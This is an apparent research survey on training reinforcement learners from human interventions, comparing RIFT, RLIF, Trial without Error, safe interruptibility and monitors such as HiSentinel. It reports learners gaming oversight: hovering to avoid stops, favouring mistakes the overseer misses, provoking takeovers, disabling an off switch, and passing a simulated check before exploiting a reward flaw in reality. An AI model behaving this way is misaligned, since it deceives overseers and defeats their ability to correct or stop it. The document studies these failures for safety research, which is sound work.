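Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to let the learner's earlier training decide what the interventions leave open. The method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀, such as one cloned from demonstrations. It then maximizes the expected value of

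Σ γᵗ (−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π(sₜ), π₀(sₜ))).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over the actions the new policy takes. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The weight ω sets the penalty for departing from the prior relative to the penalty for an intervention.

In practice, training goes as follows:

1. The learner acts until the episode ends or the overseer presses an emergency stop.
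2. The computer stores each step with a reward of −1 if the overseer stopped it and 0 otherwise.
3. An algorithm called residual Q-learning updates the policy. It adds this new reward to whatever reward the prior policy would be optimal for, and needs only the prior's action probabilities to do so.
4. The updated policy acts in the next round, and the old data remain usable.

To see what the extra term does in a single choice, suppose the prior policy crashes with probability 0.3, hovers with probability 0.2 and lands with probability 0.5, and the overseer intervenes only on a crash. The best new policy gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) × exp(−φ(a)/ω). The table compares the results for this prior with those for a uniform prior, which gives each action a probability of one third.

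| ω | Crash, hover, land with this prior | Crash, hover, land with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28, 0.21, 0.51 | 0.31, 0.34, 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.14, 0.25, 0.62 | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.00, 0.29, 0.71 | 0.00, 0.50, 0.50 |

As ω shrinks towards zero, crashes disappear and RIFT's probabilities of landing and hovering approach 0.71 and 0.29, the same 5 to 2 ratio as in the prior. With a uniform prior, the interventions also remove the crash, but they leave landing and hovering equally likely.

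Pronovost and colleagues prove a general version of this for tasks with many steps, provided that some policy avoids all interventions. As ω tends to zero, RIFT becomes equivalent to reinforcement learning restricted to the actions on the face, with a reward of ln π₀(a | s) and a bonus for varied choices. In the example, landing earns ln 0.5 = −0.69 and hovering earns ln 0.2 = −1.61. A uniform prior gives every action the same reward, which has the same effect as no reward. This is how they explain RLIF, whose learning algorithm also encourages varied actions but has no prior.

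The uniform prior can also leave the learner slightly worse than it started. At ω = 10, the crash probability rises from 0.30 to 0.31. RIFT cannot make the intervention rate worse in this way, because its prior has a departure penalty of zero, so any policy with a better total must offset its own penalty with fewer interventions.

This guarantee covers the intervention rate, not success at the task, and lowering the first can also lower the second. Suppose each attempt to land has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of provoking an intervention, and the prior policy attempts a landing in 90% of flights and otherwise hovers. It lands in 54% of flights and provokes an intervention in 36%. With ω = 0.1, RIFT would attempt a landing in only 14% of flights, so interventions would fall to 6% and landings to 8%. The prior helps the learner choose among policies that avoid interventions, but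 if every way of doing the task risks an intervention, a small ω favours doing nothing.

No other way of choosing a policy from the face would be right for every task either. Pronovost and colleagues show that, whichever policy a method selects, some reward would make a different policy on the face better. How much RIFT helps depends on whether the prior already contains something true about the task.

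### Experiments with simulated overseers

Pronovost and colleagues compared RIFT with RLIF on Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, running (Half Cheetah) and walking (Bipedal Walker). They cloned prior policies of varying quality from a well-trained policy's demonstrations. The simulated overseer used the well-trained policy's values to judge the learner. In Lunar Lander, they set B to 1, 3 or 5 for high, medium or low informativeness.

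RLIF did well when the interventions were highly informative and got worse as B rose, while RIFT improved on the prior across the range. The difference between the two was largest when the interventions were uninformative and the prior was good, as the theory predicts. RLIF sometimes failed in less obvious ways than hovering. In Half Cheetah, it learned to bounce up and down while moving forward slowly.

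They then made the simulated overseer in Lunar Lander less reliable. In some runs, each stop came a fixed number of steps late. In others, the overseer stopped the craft for no reason or failed to stop it at steps that met the rule. The table gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals.

| Overseer | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% ± 16 | 99% ± 0 |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27% ± 25 | 100% ± 0 |
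| Stops 32 steps late | 1% ± 2 | 99% ± 0 |
| False stop in 90% of flights | 67% ± 14 | 91% ± 3 |
| False stop in 98% of flights | 43% ± 19 | 78% ± 7 |
| False stop in 99% of flights | 59% ± 24 | 61% ± 17 |
| Misses 90% of the steps it should stop | 45% ± 24 | 99% ± 1 |
| Misses 99% of the steps it should stop | 20% ± 19 | 95% ± 2 |

Missed interventions do little harm to RIFT because they mainly shrink the average penalty. If the overseer misses 90% of bad steps, the expected reward for each is −0.1 instead of −1, which still ranks it below a good step. False stops do more damage because they end the flight, so the learner seldom sees a landing. Even so, RIFT kept a clear advantage until false stops affected 99% of flights, when the two methods performed equally well. RIFT scored about 99% throughout the delay tests, which shows that it can tolerate delay on this task but not how much delay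 would lower its score on a harder one.

In another set of experiments, the overseer used simple physical limits, such as one on vertical speed, that the well-trained policy never exceeded. Both learners avoided interventions, but RLIF did so by staying off the ground, and its behaviour differed from one training run to the next. RIFT generally landed. But when the limits covered only horizontal movement, some RIFT policies crashed into the ground. The prior can prevent some of the failures that the overseer's limits do not cover, but not all of them.

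When the researchers tightened the limit on vertical speed until it ruled out the well-trained policy's landings, RIFT approached more slowly than any policy it had learned from and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. A slow landing without interventions was still possible in this task, unlike in the earlier example, where every attempt carried a risk.

In the most direct test of the theory, Pronovost and colleagues trained a prior from scratch on the intervention reward alone. According to the theory, this prior should be useless, because it held no information about the task beyond what the interventions would supply anyway. It succeeded in nearly half of its flights, but training it further with RIFT barely changed its success rate. This suggests that RIFT's advantage comes from the information about the task in the prior, and not merely from starting with a policy that works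 some of the time.

An emergency stop ends the training episode, and many reinforcement learning programs treat the end of an episode as the loss of all future reward. If the next state is worth 50 points and γ is 0.99, that loss is 49.5 points, far more than the intervention penalty of 1. When Pronovost and colleagues tried this with the penalty set to zero, the learner still put avoiding interventions ahead of landing. They therefore count the value of the next state as if the episode had continued. Without this correction, the learner could hover instead of landing, even with a good prior.

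RLIF was at some disadvantage in these comparisons. The baseline was RIFT with ω set to 0, and its data contained no corrections because the overseer only pressed a stop button. Luo and colleagues' learners also had the overseer's takeovers and a set of demonstrations. The steps in that extra data earn a reward of 0, as hovering does, so in principle they would not make landing the better choice, but they would give the learner much more experience of landings, which might be enough in practice.

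Pronovost and colleagues used programs for all the overseers so that they could control exactly when interventions happened. Each training run took 2.5 million steps, so a person overseeing one would have to watch for about 69 hours at ten steps per second, the rate of Luo and colleagues' robot.

### Adding a task reward

Rewarding the learner for landing is a more obvious way to stop it from hovering. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, combines a reward for completing the task with a penalty for interventions. The penalty applies to the steps just before an intervention and is largest for the last one. Only the first few interventions in an episode are penalized, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success.

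This limit matters for the lander that succeeds in 60% of its attempts. If landing gives a reward of 1 and an intervention gives a penalty of 0.5, an attempt averages 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, while hovering gives 0. If the penalty is 2, an attempt averages 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and hovering is again the better choice.

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) constrains the number of interventions, using an automatic controller to adjust the weight of the intervention penalty during training based on how often they occur. This is meant to keep the learner from relying on its guardian, since it could otherwise earn a high reward under supervision but be unable to finish the drive alone.

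Dropping the penalty altogether can instead lead the learner to seek interventions. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) describes how a learner that gives high value to human driving may steer off the road on purpose to make the person take over and demonstrate. To prevent this, the paper adds a mild penalty at the first step of each takeover, based on how far the learner's action pointed away from the person's.

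*HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports the same problem in a related driving system. Without a mechanism for minimizing interventions, the car tended to drive straight at the road boundary and succeeded in 2% of tests. A version with this mechanism but without one for limiting disturbance to other traffic succeeded in 85%. Avoiding interventions may therefore be a necessary part of the objective even where it isn't sufficient.

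The same experiments suggest that frequent takeovers help. When the human mentor took over less often, the success rate was 39.7%. This fits the idea that fewer interventions rule out fewer behaviors, but the learner also received fewer demonstrations, so having fewer signals of disapproval may not be the cause.

Adding a task reward mostly sidesteps the question of whether avoiding interventions is enough. People often use interventions because they can't write a good reward, and a learner trained only on interventions still needs some other incentive to land.

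### Whether people would stop an idle machine

Defenders of avoiding interventions can reply that the hovering lander's overseer was unrealistically tolerant, since a person who wanted the craft to land would lose patience and take over. Luo and colleagues' operator intervened whenever the robot seemed to be performing poorly, whether or not it was in danger. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes people as intervening when a robot's exploration becomes "unsafe or unproductive", and *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* has a guardian that acts on inefficient as well as dangerous driving. Teegavarapu and colleagues' human study supports this reply, finding that people take over when progress stalls.

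If people do behave this way, the theory implies that the face is much smaller than in the lander example. The formula for φ(s, a) doesn't describe such an overseer directly, because a lander that has hovered for one second is in the same state as one that has hovered for a minute. But if the state includes the time spent hovering, the overseer's rule can become stricter as that time increases, so that a policy that hovers indefinitely triggers an intervention and is no longer on the face.

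The evidence that people would stop an idle machine is weaker than it looks, because much of it, including Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding, may reflect researchers' instructions to supervisors. Someone without such instructions might watch only for danger. The rule that best fitted participants' behaviour in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study also responds more to setbacks than to a lack of progress, so a lander hovering steadily would not count as stalled.

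The effort of intervening also matters, as it does in MILE's model of the overseer. If intervening is demanding, an overseer will seldom do it just to prevent one more second of hovering.

The kind of intervention available may matter even more. A person who can take the controls has good reason to do so when a robot is idle, because they can move the task along, but a person with only an emergency stop gains little by stopping a robot that is already doing nothing. Pronovost and colleagues studied emergency stops, while the people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study took over with a 3D mouse, so both sides may be right about their own settings.

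The overseer's role could also change as developers automate supervision. In *UniIntervene++*, a second learning agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to hand back control, and a person remains only as a safety backup. The person would then intervene mostly to prevent danger, and avoiding interventions of that kind leaves the most undetermined about how to do the task.

Existing trials with people don't settle whether avoiding interventions is enough to learn the task. Luo and colleagues' robot learned to insert a peg without stalling, but it started with five demonstrations and each episode lasted at most five seconds. RLIF failed under Teegavarapu and colleagues' four supervisors, but the training budget was short. The intervention rate would help explain such a failure, because a learner that has found a way to idle should receive few interventions, while one that is still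 learning slowly should receive many.

A better test would measure informativeness with real people. Researchers could prepare policies of known quality, including some that are safe but idle, and ask people to supervise them without instructions about progress. Half of the supervisors could have an emergency stop, and the other half could take over control. Researchers could then estimate the quantity in Pronovost and colleagues' formula by taking the difference in task reward between the best and worst of the policies that people interrupted least. If people interrupted idle policies as often as dangerous ones, a learner with no prior and no task reward could learn a good deal from avoiding interventions, but if they let the idle policies run, the learner would need a prior or a task reward.

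## Whether learning from interventions makes a system safer

A person who takes over from a learner can prevent an accident during training, but that does not show that the trained policy will be safe once nobody is watching. In the corridor episode, the car never touches a wall because the overseer steers it away, and the next policy may drift just as far. Safety during training depends mainly on how reliably someone or something steps in, but afterwards it depends on what the learner has learned from the training signal, including how to respond to the overseer.

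### Blocking dangerous actions during training

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, studied whether a learner could master a task by reinforcement learning without causing a single catastrophe along the way. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The learner proposes an action, and a person checks it before it takes effect.
2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the learner receives a penalty in place of the usual reward.
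3. The computer records each state, each proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
4. A neural network called the Blocker learns from this record to imitate the person's decisions. It then replaces the person and never stops supervising.

The researchers tried the scheme on three Atari games, in which they declared certain outcomes catastrophic. Two of them acted as overseers. An overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours, and the Blocker then supervised the game at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours.

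| Game | Outcome declared catastrophic | Catastrophes without oversight | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | the paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | over 10,000 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | the learner shoots its own barriers | over 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | the learner loses a life on the first level | over 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

In Road Runner, blocking cut the death rate by a factor of 50, but a million frames would still contain about 100 deaths. An earlier version of the Blocker did much worse. A learner in this game can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by moving on to the second, so the task reward favoured dying. The death rate was very low early in training, but after about 16 million frames it rose almost to the level without oversight, because the learner had found a way of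 dying that the Blocker did not recognize. The learner could find it without a plan, because it explored at random and training reinforced whatever earned more points.

In these games, a person could prevent every catastrophe at the last moment without any skill at the game. Saunders and colleagues point out that some driving accidents become unavoidable well before they happen, and they expect their scheme to be less useful for those.

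Even in Pong, where the Blocker stopped every catastrophe, the learner kept attempting them, roughly once every 80 episodes. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned about a danger that no longer appears in its recent training data. When they froze the policy and made it always choose its most probable action, the attempts stopped. In Pong, the Blocker might therefore be unnecessary once the policy stops learning, but it would be needed for as long as learning continues. A comparison learner that received the penalties but was never blocked kept causing catastrophes in all three games.

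The human effort required depends on how often the learner tries something dangerous:

(hours of watching) = (time per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed to train the Blocker).

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took about 4.4 hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per attempt. Once the learner has mostly stopped attempting catastrophes, it makes about 100,000 observations per attempt, and collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching. A learner that starts out fairly safe is therefore a poor source of data for a classifier meant to catch its remaining mistakes.

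### Learned interveners in 2026

Newer systems also use a trained model in place of most human interventions, but usually to finish tasks rather than to prevent harm. In *UniIntervene++*, this model chooses among three controllers for a robot arm: the policy in training, a routine that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and a program that works from estimated object positions. Its reward is the task reward minus small penalties for using assistance and for taking a long time, with no term for damage.

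Across five tasks, people controlled 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% under HIL-SERL. The final policies succeeded 89.67% of the time, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. But interventions, nearly all of them automatic, were in effect for 56.04% of the steps. The 0.77% figure measures human effort and gives almost no indication of how often the policy needed help.

The designers dealt with this by testing the policy without help. At intervals during training, the arm works unassisted for a set number of steps, and the computer checks its progress against a demonstration. Several successful tests in a row lengthen these unassisted periods, and a safety failure shortens them. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% as its separately measured success rate rose from 0 to 88.33%. This is better evidence of competence than the fall in human interventions.

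*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HiSentinel, a monitor for coding agents (language models that edit software and run commands). Before each action takes effect, the monitor can allow it, send the agent back with advice, or pause the work to ask a person for information or permission. Zhao and colleagues first train the monitor to make this decision, then freeze that part of the model and train only the part that writes the advice, so learning to write advice cannot change when the monitor intervenes. When they trained both parts together, the decisions became slightly less accurate, and the share of advice grounded in evidence fell from 76.8% to 66.9%.

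One coding agent solved 22 of 50 tasks with the larger of two monitors, instead of 15. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of the monitor's 242 interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. The size of the gain is uncertain, because a change in how the monitor stored its earlier computations lowered the total from 22 to 18, even though it altered only 13 of 896 decisions in a matched check. Versions of the monitor that raised fewer false alarms also missed more of the necessary interventions, and the agent solved only 17 or 18 tasks with them. An agent can sometimes ignore a needless warning, but nothing stops a bad action that the monitor has allowed.

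Another language model produces HiSentinel's training labels, with human checks. The labels record whether an intervention would help complete the task, so a harmful action that gets the task done could be labeled as one to allow. On a separate test of whether programming agents had behaved safely, the monitor's balanced accuracy was about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The coding agent doesn't learn from being stopped, so any benefit lasts only while the monitor is in use.

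### What the training signal rewards

When a learner does train on interventions, its later behaviour towards the overseer depends on what the training program rewards.

HG-DAgger's loss measures only how far the learner's actions differ from the overseer's. The learner's driving affects which corrections enter the data, but the loss doesn't reward the learner for causing or preventing a takeover. Learning to copy corrections therefore gives the learner no incentive to influence the overseer, though it may still copy bad driving.

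Methods that also copy the learner's own steps can favour unnoticed mistakes, even without a reward signal. Suppose a car takes a corner 100 times. It cuts the corner 10 times in view of the overseer, who takes over, and 10 times where the overseer can't see. Sirius ignores the 10 passes that led to a takeover. That leaves 90 passes, 10 of them bad, so the share of unseen mistakes rises from 10% to 11%, while the visible ones disappear from the training data. The effect is small in one round, but no later round corrects it.

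A penalty for interventions, as in RLIF, has a stronger effect because the learner searches for behaviour that is penalised less. Good driving avoids interventions, but so does hovering instead of landing, or making a mistake that the overseer cannot see or judge. Suppose one way of doing a task leads to a mistake in 10% of attempts, and the overseer notices every one. Another way leads to a mistake in 30% of attempts, but the overseer notices only a quarter of them. With a penalty of 1 per intervention, the two average −0.10 and −0.075 per attempt. The learner will learn to prefer the second, although it causes three times as many mistakes.

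If the overseer had missed three quarters of the mistakes in both cases, the averages would be −0.025 and −0.075, and the safer way would score higher. As with RIFT in Lunar Lander, mistakes missed at random do not change the ranking. The incentive is distorted when the overseer is more likely to notice mistakes in one kind of behaviour than in another. Pronovost and colleagues' experiments with missed interventions did not test this case.

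A bonus for corrections can have the opposite fault and reward the learner for needing help, which Q-OIL's two critics are designed to prevent.

### Algorithms that ignore interruptions

Even when interventions carry no penalty or bonus, they can change what a reinforcement learner does by interrupting its progress towards other rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go out and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. The designer wants the robot to go out, but the shutdowns make going out less rewarding, so the robot may learn to stay indoors.

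Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it eventually learns. It should come to choose the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether it does so can depend on a small detail of the algorithm. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both update the value of an action towards the reward r plus the discounted value of what comes next:

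- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action available in the next state.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the robot actually carries out next.

Suppose the robot does one job per shift, γ is 0.9, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box but none for going out. Under Q-learning, the best next action is to carry a box, so going out is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Under Sarsa, the next action is a shutdown half the time, so going out is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the robot stays inside. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by drawing a′ from the robot's own policy instead of using the action the person imposed, which returns the value to 0.9.

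Q-learning gives this result only if the log records the action the robot carried out, in this case shutting down. If the log instead records that the robot chose to carry a box and received no reward, Q-learning will estimate that carrying boxes works only half the time, and the robot will also stay inside. The log of the corridor episode has the required information because it records the action the car carried out and who chose it.

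The proof for Q-learning rests on several further conditions:

- The reward is correct for the task, and interruptions do not change it.
- The world has a finite number of states, and the learner can get from any of them to any other. This excludes permanent damage, which is what many emergency stops are meant to prevent.
- The learner keeps trying every action in every state forever.
- The stop button sometimes has no effect, although it becomes more reliable over time.

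The last condition is necessary because a robot that is always shut down in the rain never learns the value of carrying a box in the rain. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button fails with probability c/ln t at step t, where c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the button would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but gives the learner less of the experience it needs. The result describes what learning rules reward in the long run. It is not a practical design, because few people would accept an unreliable emergency stop early in training.

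*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended the analysis to anything that changes a learner's actions, such as a supervisor, a safety filter or a damaged motor. Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves were random.

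| Algorithm | How it values what comes next | Disabled the off switch | Drank the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | assumes the best available action | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | assumes an action from its own policy | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | uses the action actually carried out | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | compares whole policies by total reward | yes | no |

Virtual Sarsa, the repaired version of Sarsa, ignores interruptions even though it learns the value of its own current policy. This contradicts earlier researchers' suggestion that ignoring interruptions depends on whether an algorithm can learn from actions its policy didn't choose. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly over policies adapt to interruptions. At least one such method does, namely evolution strategies, which try out altered policies and keep those that earn the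 most.

No algorithm did well in both environments. A learner that ignores a supervisor's changes to its actions will also ignore damage that changes them in the same way. Designers can avoid this by deciding, for each kind of change, whether to record the learner's action from before or after the change, but they have to know in advance which changes the learner should ignore.

In a third test, the reward had a flaw that the agent could exploit, and a supervisor checked the agent's policy in simulation before letting it act for real. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and the supervisor consistently caught it. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that passed the check and then exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning earned much less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because its failures show the overseer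 that the reward is wrong.

These results support the concern about penalties only indirectly, because they apply to interventions that leave the reward unchanged. RLIF makes the reward depend on interventions by design, and no choice of algorithm can then make a learner indifferent to them. For example, if the warehouse robot also receives −1 whenever going out leads to a shutdown, going out is worth −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4, and even Q-learning keeps the robot indoors.

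Safe interruptibility also conflicts with much of interactive imitation learning. A robot that ignores shutdowns when it learns gets no information from them, even if the person shut it down because it was about to hit someone. Copying avoids much of this conflict, since the learner uses what the overseer did during the takeover without being rewarded or punished for the takeover itself. Methods that combine corrections with a task reward may avoid much of it too. Q-OIL's task critic, for example, values the next state by the action that the current policy would take there, as Virtual Sarsa does. That suggests its values should depend little on who acts next, but the convergence proofs cover tables of values and not the neural networks that Q-OIL uses.

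### Imitation and approval

Copying corrections is a form of imitation, and avoiding interventions is a crude form of seeking approval. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares imitation and approval as ways of controlling more capable systems. He thinks approval suits weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the person judging them, and imitation suits very powerful ones, which can reproduce what a person would do. Real systems are likely to be strong in some respects and weak in others, so a system might be able to manipulate its overseer before it can imitate them.

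He proposes a compromise in which the person does the task in a way that the machine can imitate. An evaluator tries to tell their outputs apart. The machine is trained to match the person's behavior, while the person also tries to behave like the machine but must always complete the task. In the corridor, an overseer who would normally correct the drift with a quick swerve might steer back gradually instead, because the learner can reproduce that. Only the person chooses actions for their results, so the machine has no incentive to bring about any outcome in the world. However, the machine can learn only tasks that it and the person can do in the same way, and the evaluator must be able to recognize success.

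Researchers disagree about how far imitation can be trusted. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano says a system that only copies its user is more sensible than it first appears but "ultimately seriously flawed". In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue against six arguments, including one of Christiano's, that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. Even if they are right, a corridor car that imitated its ten corrections perfectly could still need rescuing in every episode.

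Limiting how far ahead the learner plans can also make training on approval less risky. With γ = 0.99, RLIF assigns step 10 of the corridor log a value of −0.74, so training can reinforce an early action for preventing an intervention thirty steps later. This is how the car learns not to drift, but it would equally reinforce an early action that made the overseer less likely to notice the drift. With γ = 0, only step 40 receives a penalty, so the learner has no reason to prepare for later judgments, but it also has no reason to correct the drift before the last moment.

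MONA, a method David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed in an interview (Filan, 2025), addresses this problem. The learner optimizes each action only for a person's immediate approval, and the person looks ahead when judging whether the action seems good in general. In the corridor, the person could give a low rating to going straight at step 30 because they can see where it leads. A takeover log doesn't contain such judgments, so someone, or a model trained to predict their ratings, would have to judge the learner's individual actions. Human-gated intervention was meant to avoid that work.

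### When inaction isn't approval

All of these incentives depend on an overseer who notices mistakes. In Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner experiment, the overseers were researchers who knew exactly what to look for and had slowed the game down to make their job easier, but they still mislabelled some of the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker. After they spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This was one game with an unusually unforgiving reward, but it shows that a modest number of human errors can matter a great deal when a classifier learns from them.

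Even an attentive person may react too slowly for their inaction to show approval of each action. In Pong, the overseer needed an average of 0.8 seconds per observation. Luo and colleagues' robot acted ten times per second, so it would carry out eight more actions while a person with that reaction time judged one. Not intervening can at best mean that the person found the overall movement acceptable.

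Some mistakes also stay invisible until it is too late to fix them. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half of the agents had made their decisive mistake by step 7, and recovery became impossible around step 12, but the first visible failure came around step 16. An overseer who waited for visible trouble would have let the decisive mistake pass, and a method like EIL with a short blame window would then label that mistake good enough.

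Zhu and colleagues list growing trust as one cause of late takeovers, and it makes the problem worse because it changes over time. The person supervising *UniIntervene++* was in control for fewer than 8 steps in every 1,000. This saves a lot of effort if they stay alert, but they may come to expect that nothing will happen, and the log would not show this until they needed to intervene.

### The intervention rate as a safety measure

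The intervention rate can fall because the learner makes fewer mistakes or because the overseer responds to a smaller share of them. The rate is the frequency of mistakes multiplied by the share that the overseer responds to, plus any unnecessary interventions, so a falling rate does not by itself show that a system is becoming safer.

Suppose a car makes a serious mistake in 100 of 1,000 episodes, with at most one mistake per episode. The overseer notices 80% of the mistakes and never intervenes without cause. A month later, interventions have halved. The table compares two explanations.

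| | First month | Attention halves | Driving improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a serious mistake | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Share of mistakes noticed | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Interventions | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Mistakes nobody stopped | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| Mistakes among episodes without an intervention | 2.2% | 6.3% | 1.0% |

The intervention rate falls from 8% to 4% in both cases. If attention has halved, 60 mistakes go unstopped, compared with 20 before and 10 if the driving had improved. The training data also get worse, because EIL would treat all 60 as good enough and Sirius would copy them.

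Several checks can tell the two explanations apart:

- Review a random sample of episodes in which nobody intervened, using someone who did not supervise them. In 200 such episodes, they should find about 12 mistakes if attention has halved and about 2 if the driving has improved.
- Measure how often the overseer notices known mistakes, by inserting them into a simulator or into recordings that the overseer believes are live. If they catch 40%, then 40 interventions imply 40/0.4 = 100 mistakes. If they catch 80%, the same number implies 50. The inserted mistakes must be about as hard to notice as real ones.
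- Record harm and near misses with instruments that do not depend on the overseer, such as contact sensors or the car's smallest distance from a wall.
- Compare how late the takeovers come. If the average distance from the wall at takeover shrinks from forty centimetres to twenty, the overseer has become slower or more tolerant, even if the learner has also improved.
- Test the policy without help, somewhere it can fail safely, on the same routes and in the same conditions each time.
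- Count automatic interventions as well as human ones. *UniIntervene++* shows how far apart the two can be.

These checks matter most for a learner trained to avoid interventions. RLIF directly trains the policy to lower the intervention rate, whereas training by copying does not. A low rate under RLIF may therefore show only that the policy has learned to avoid interventions.

Rare catastrophes remain hard to rule out. A reviewer who finds no mistakes in 200 episodes can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of such episodes contain one. A learner that is still training can also become more dangerous after passing every check, as the Road Runner learner did after 16 million frames, so developers would have to repeat the checks as long as the policy keeps changing.
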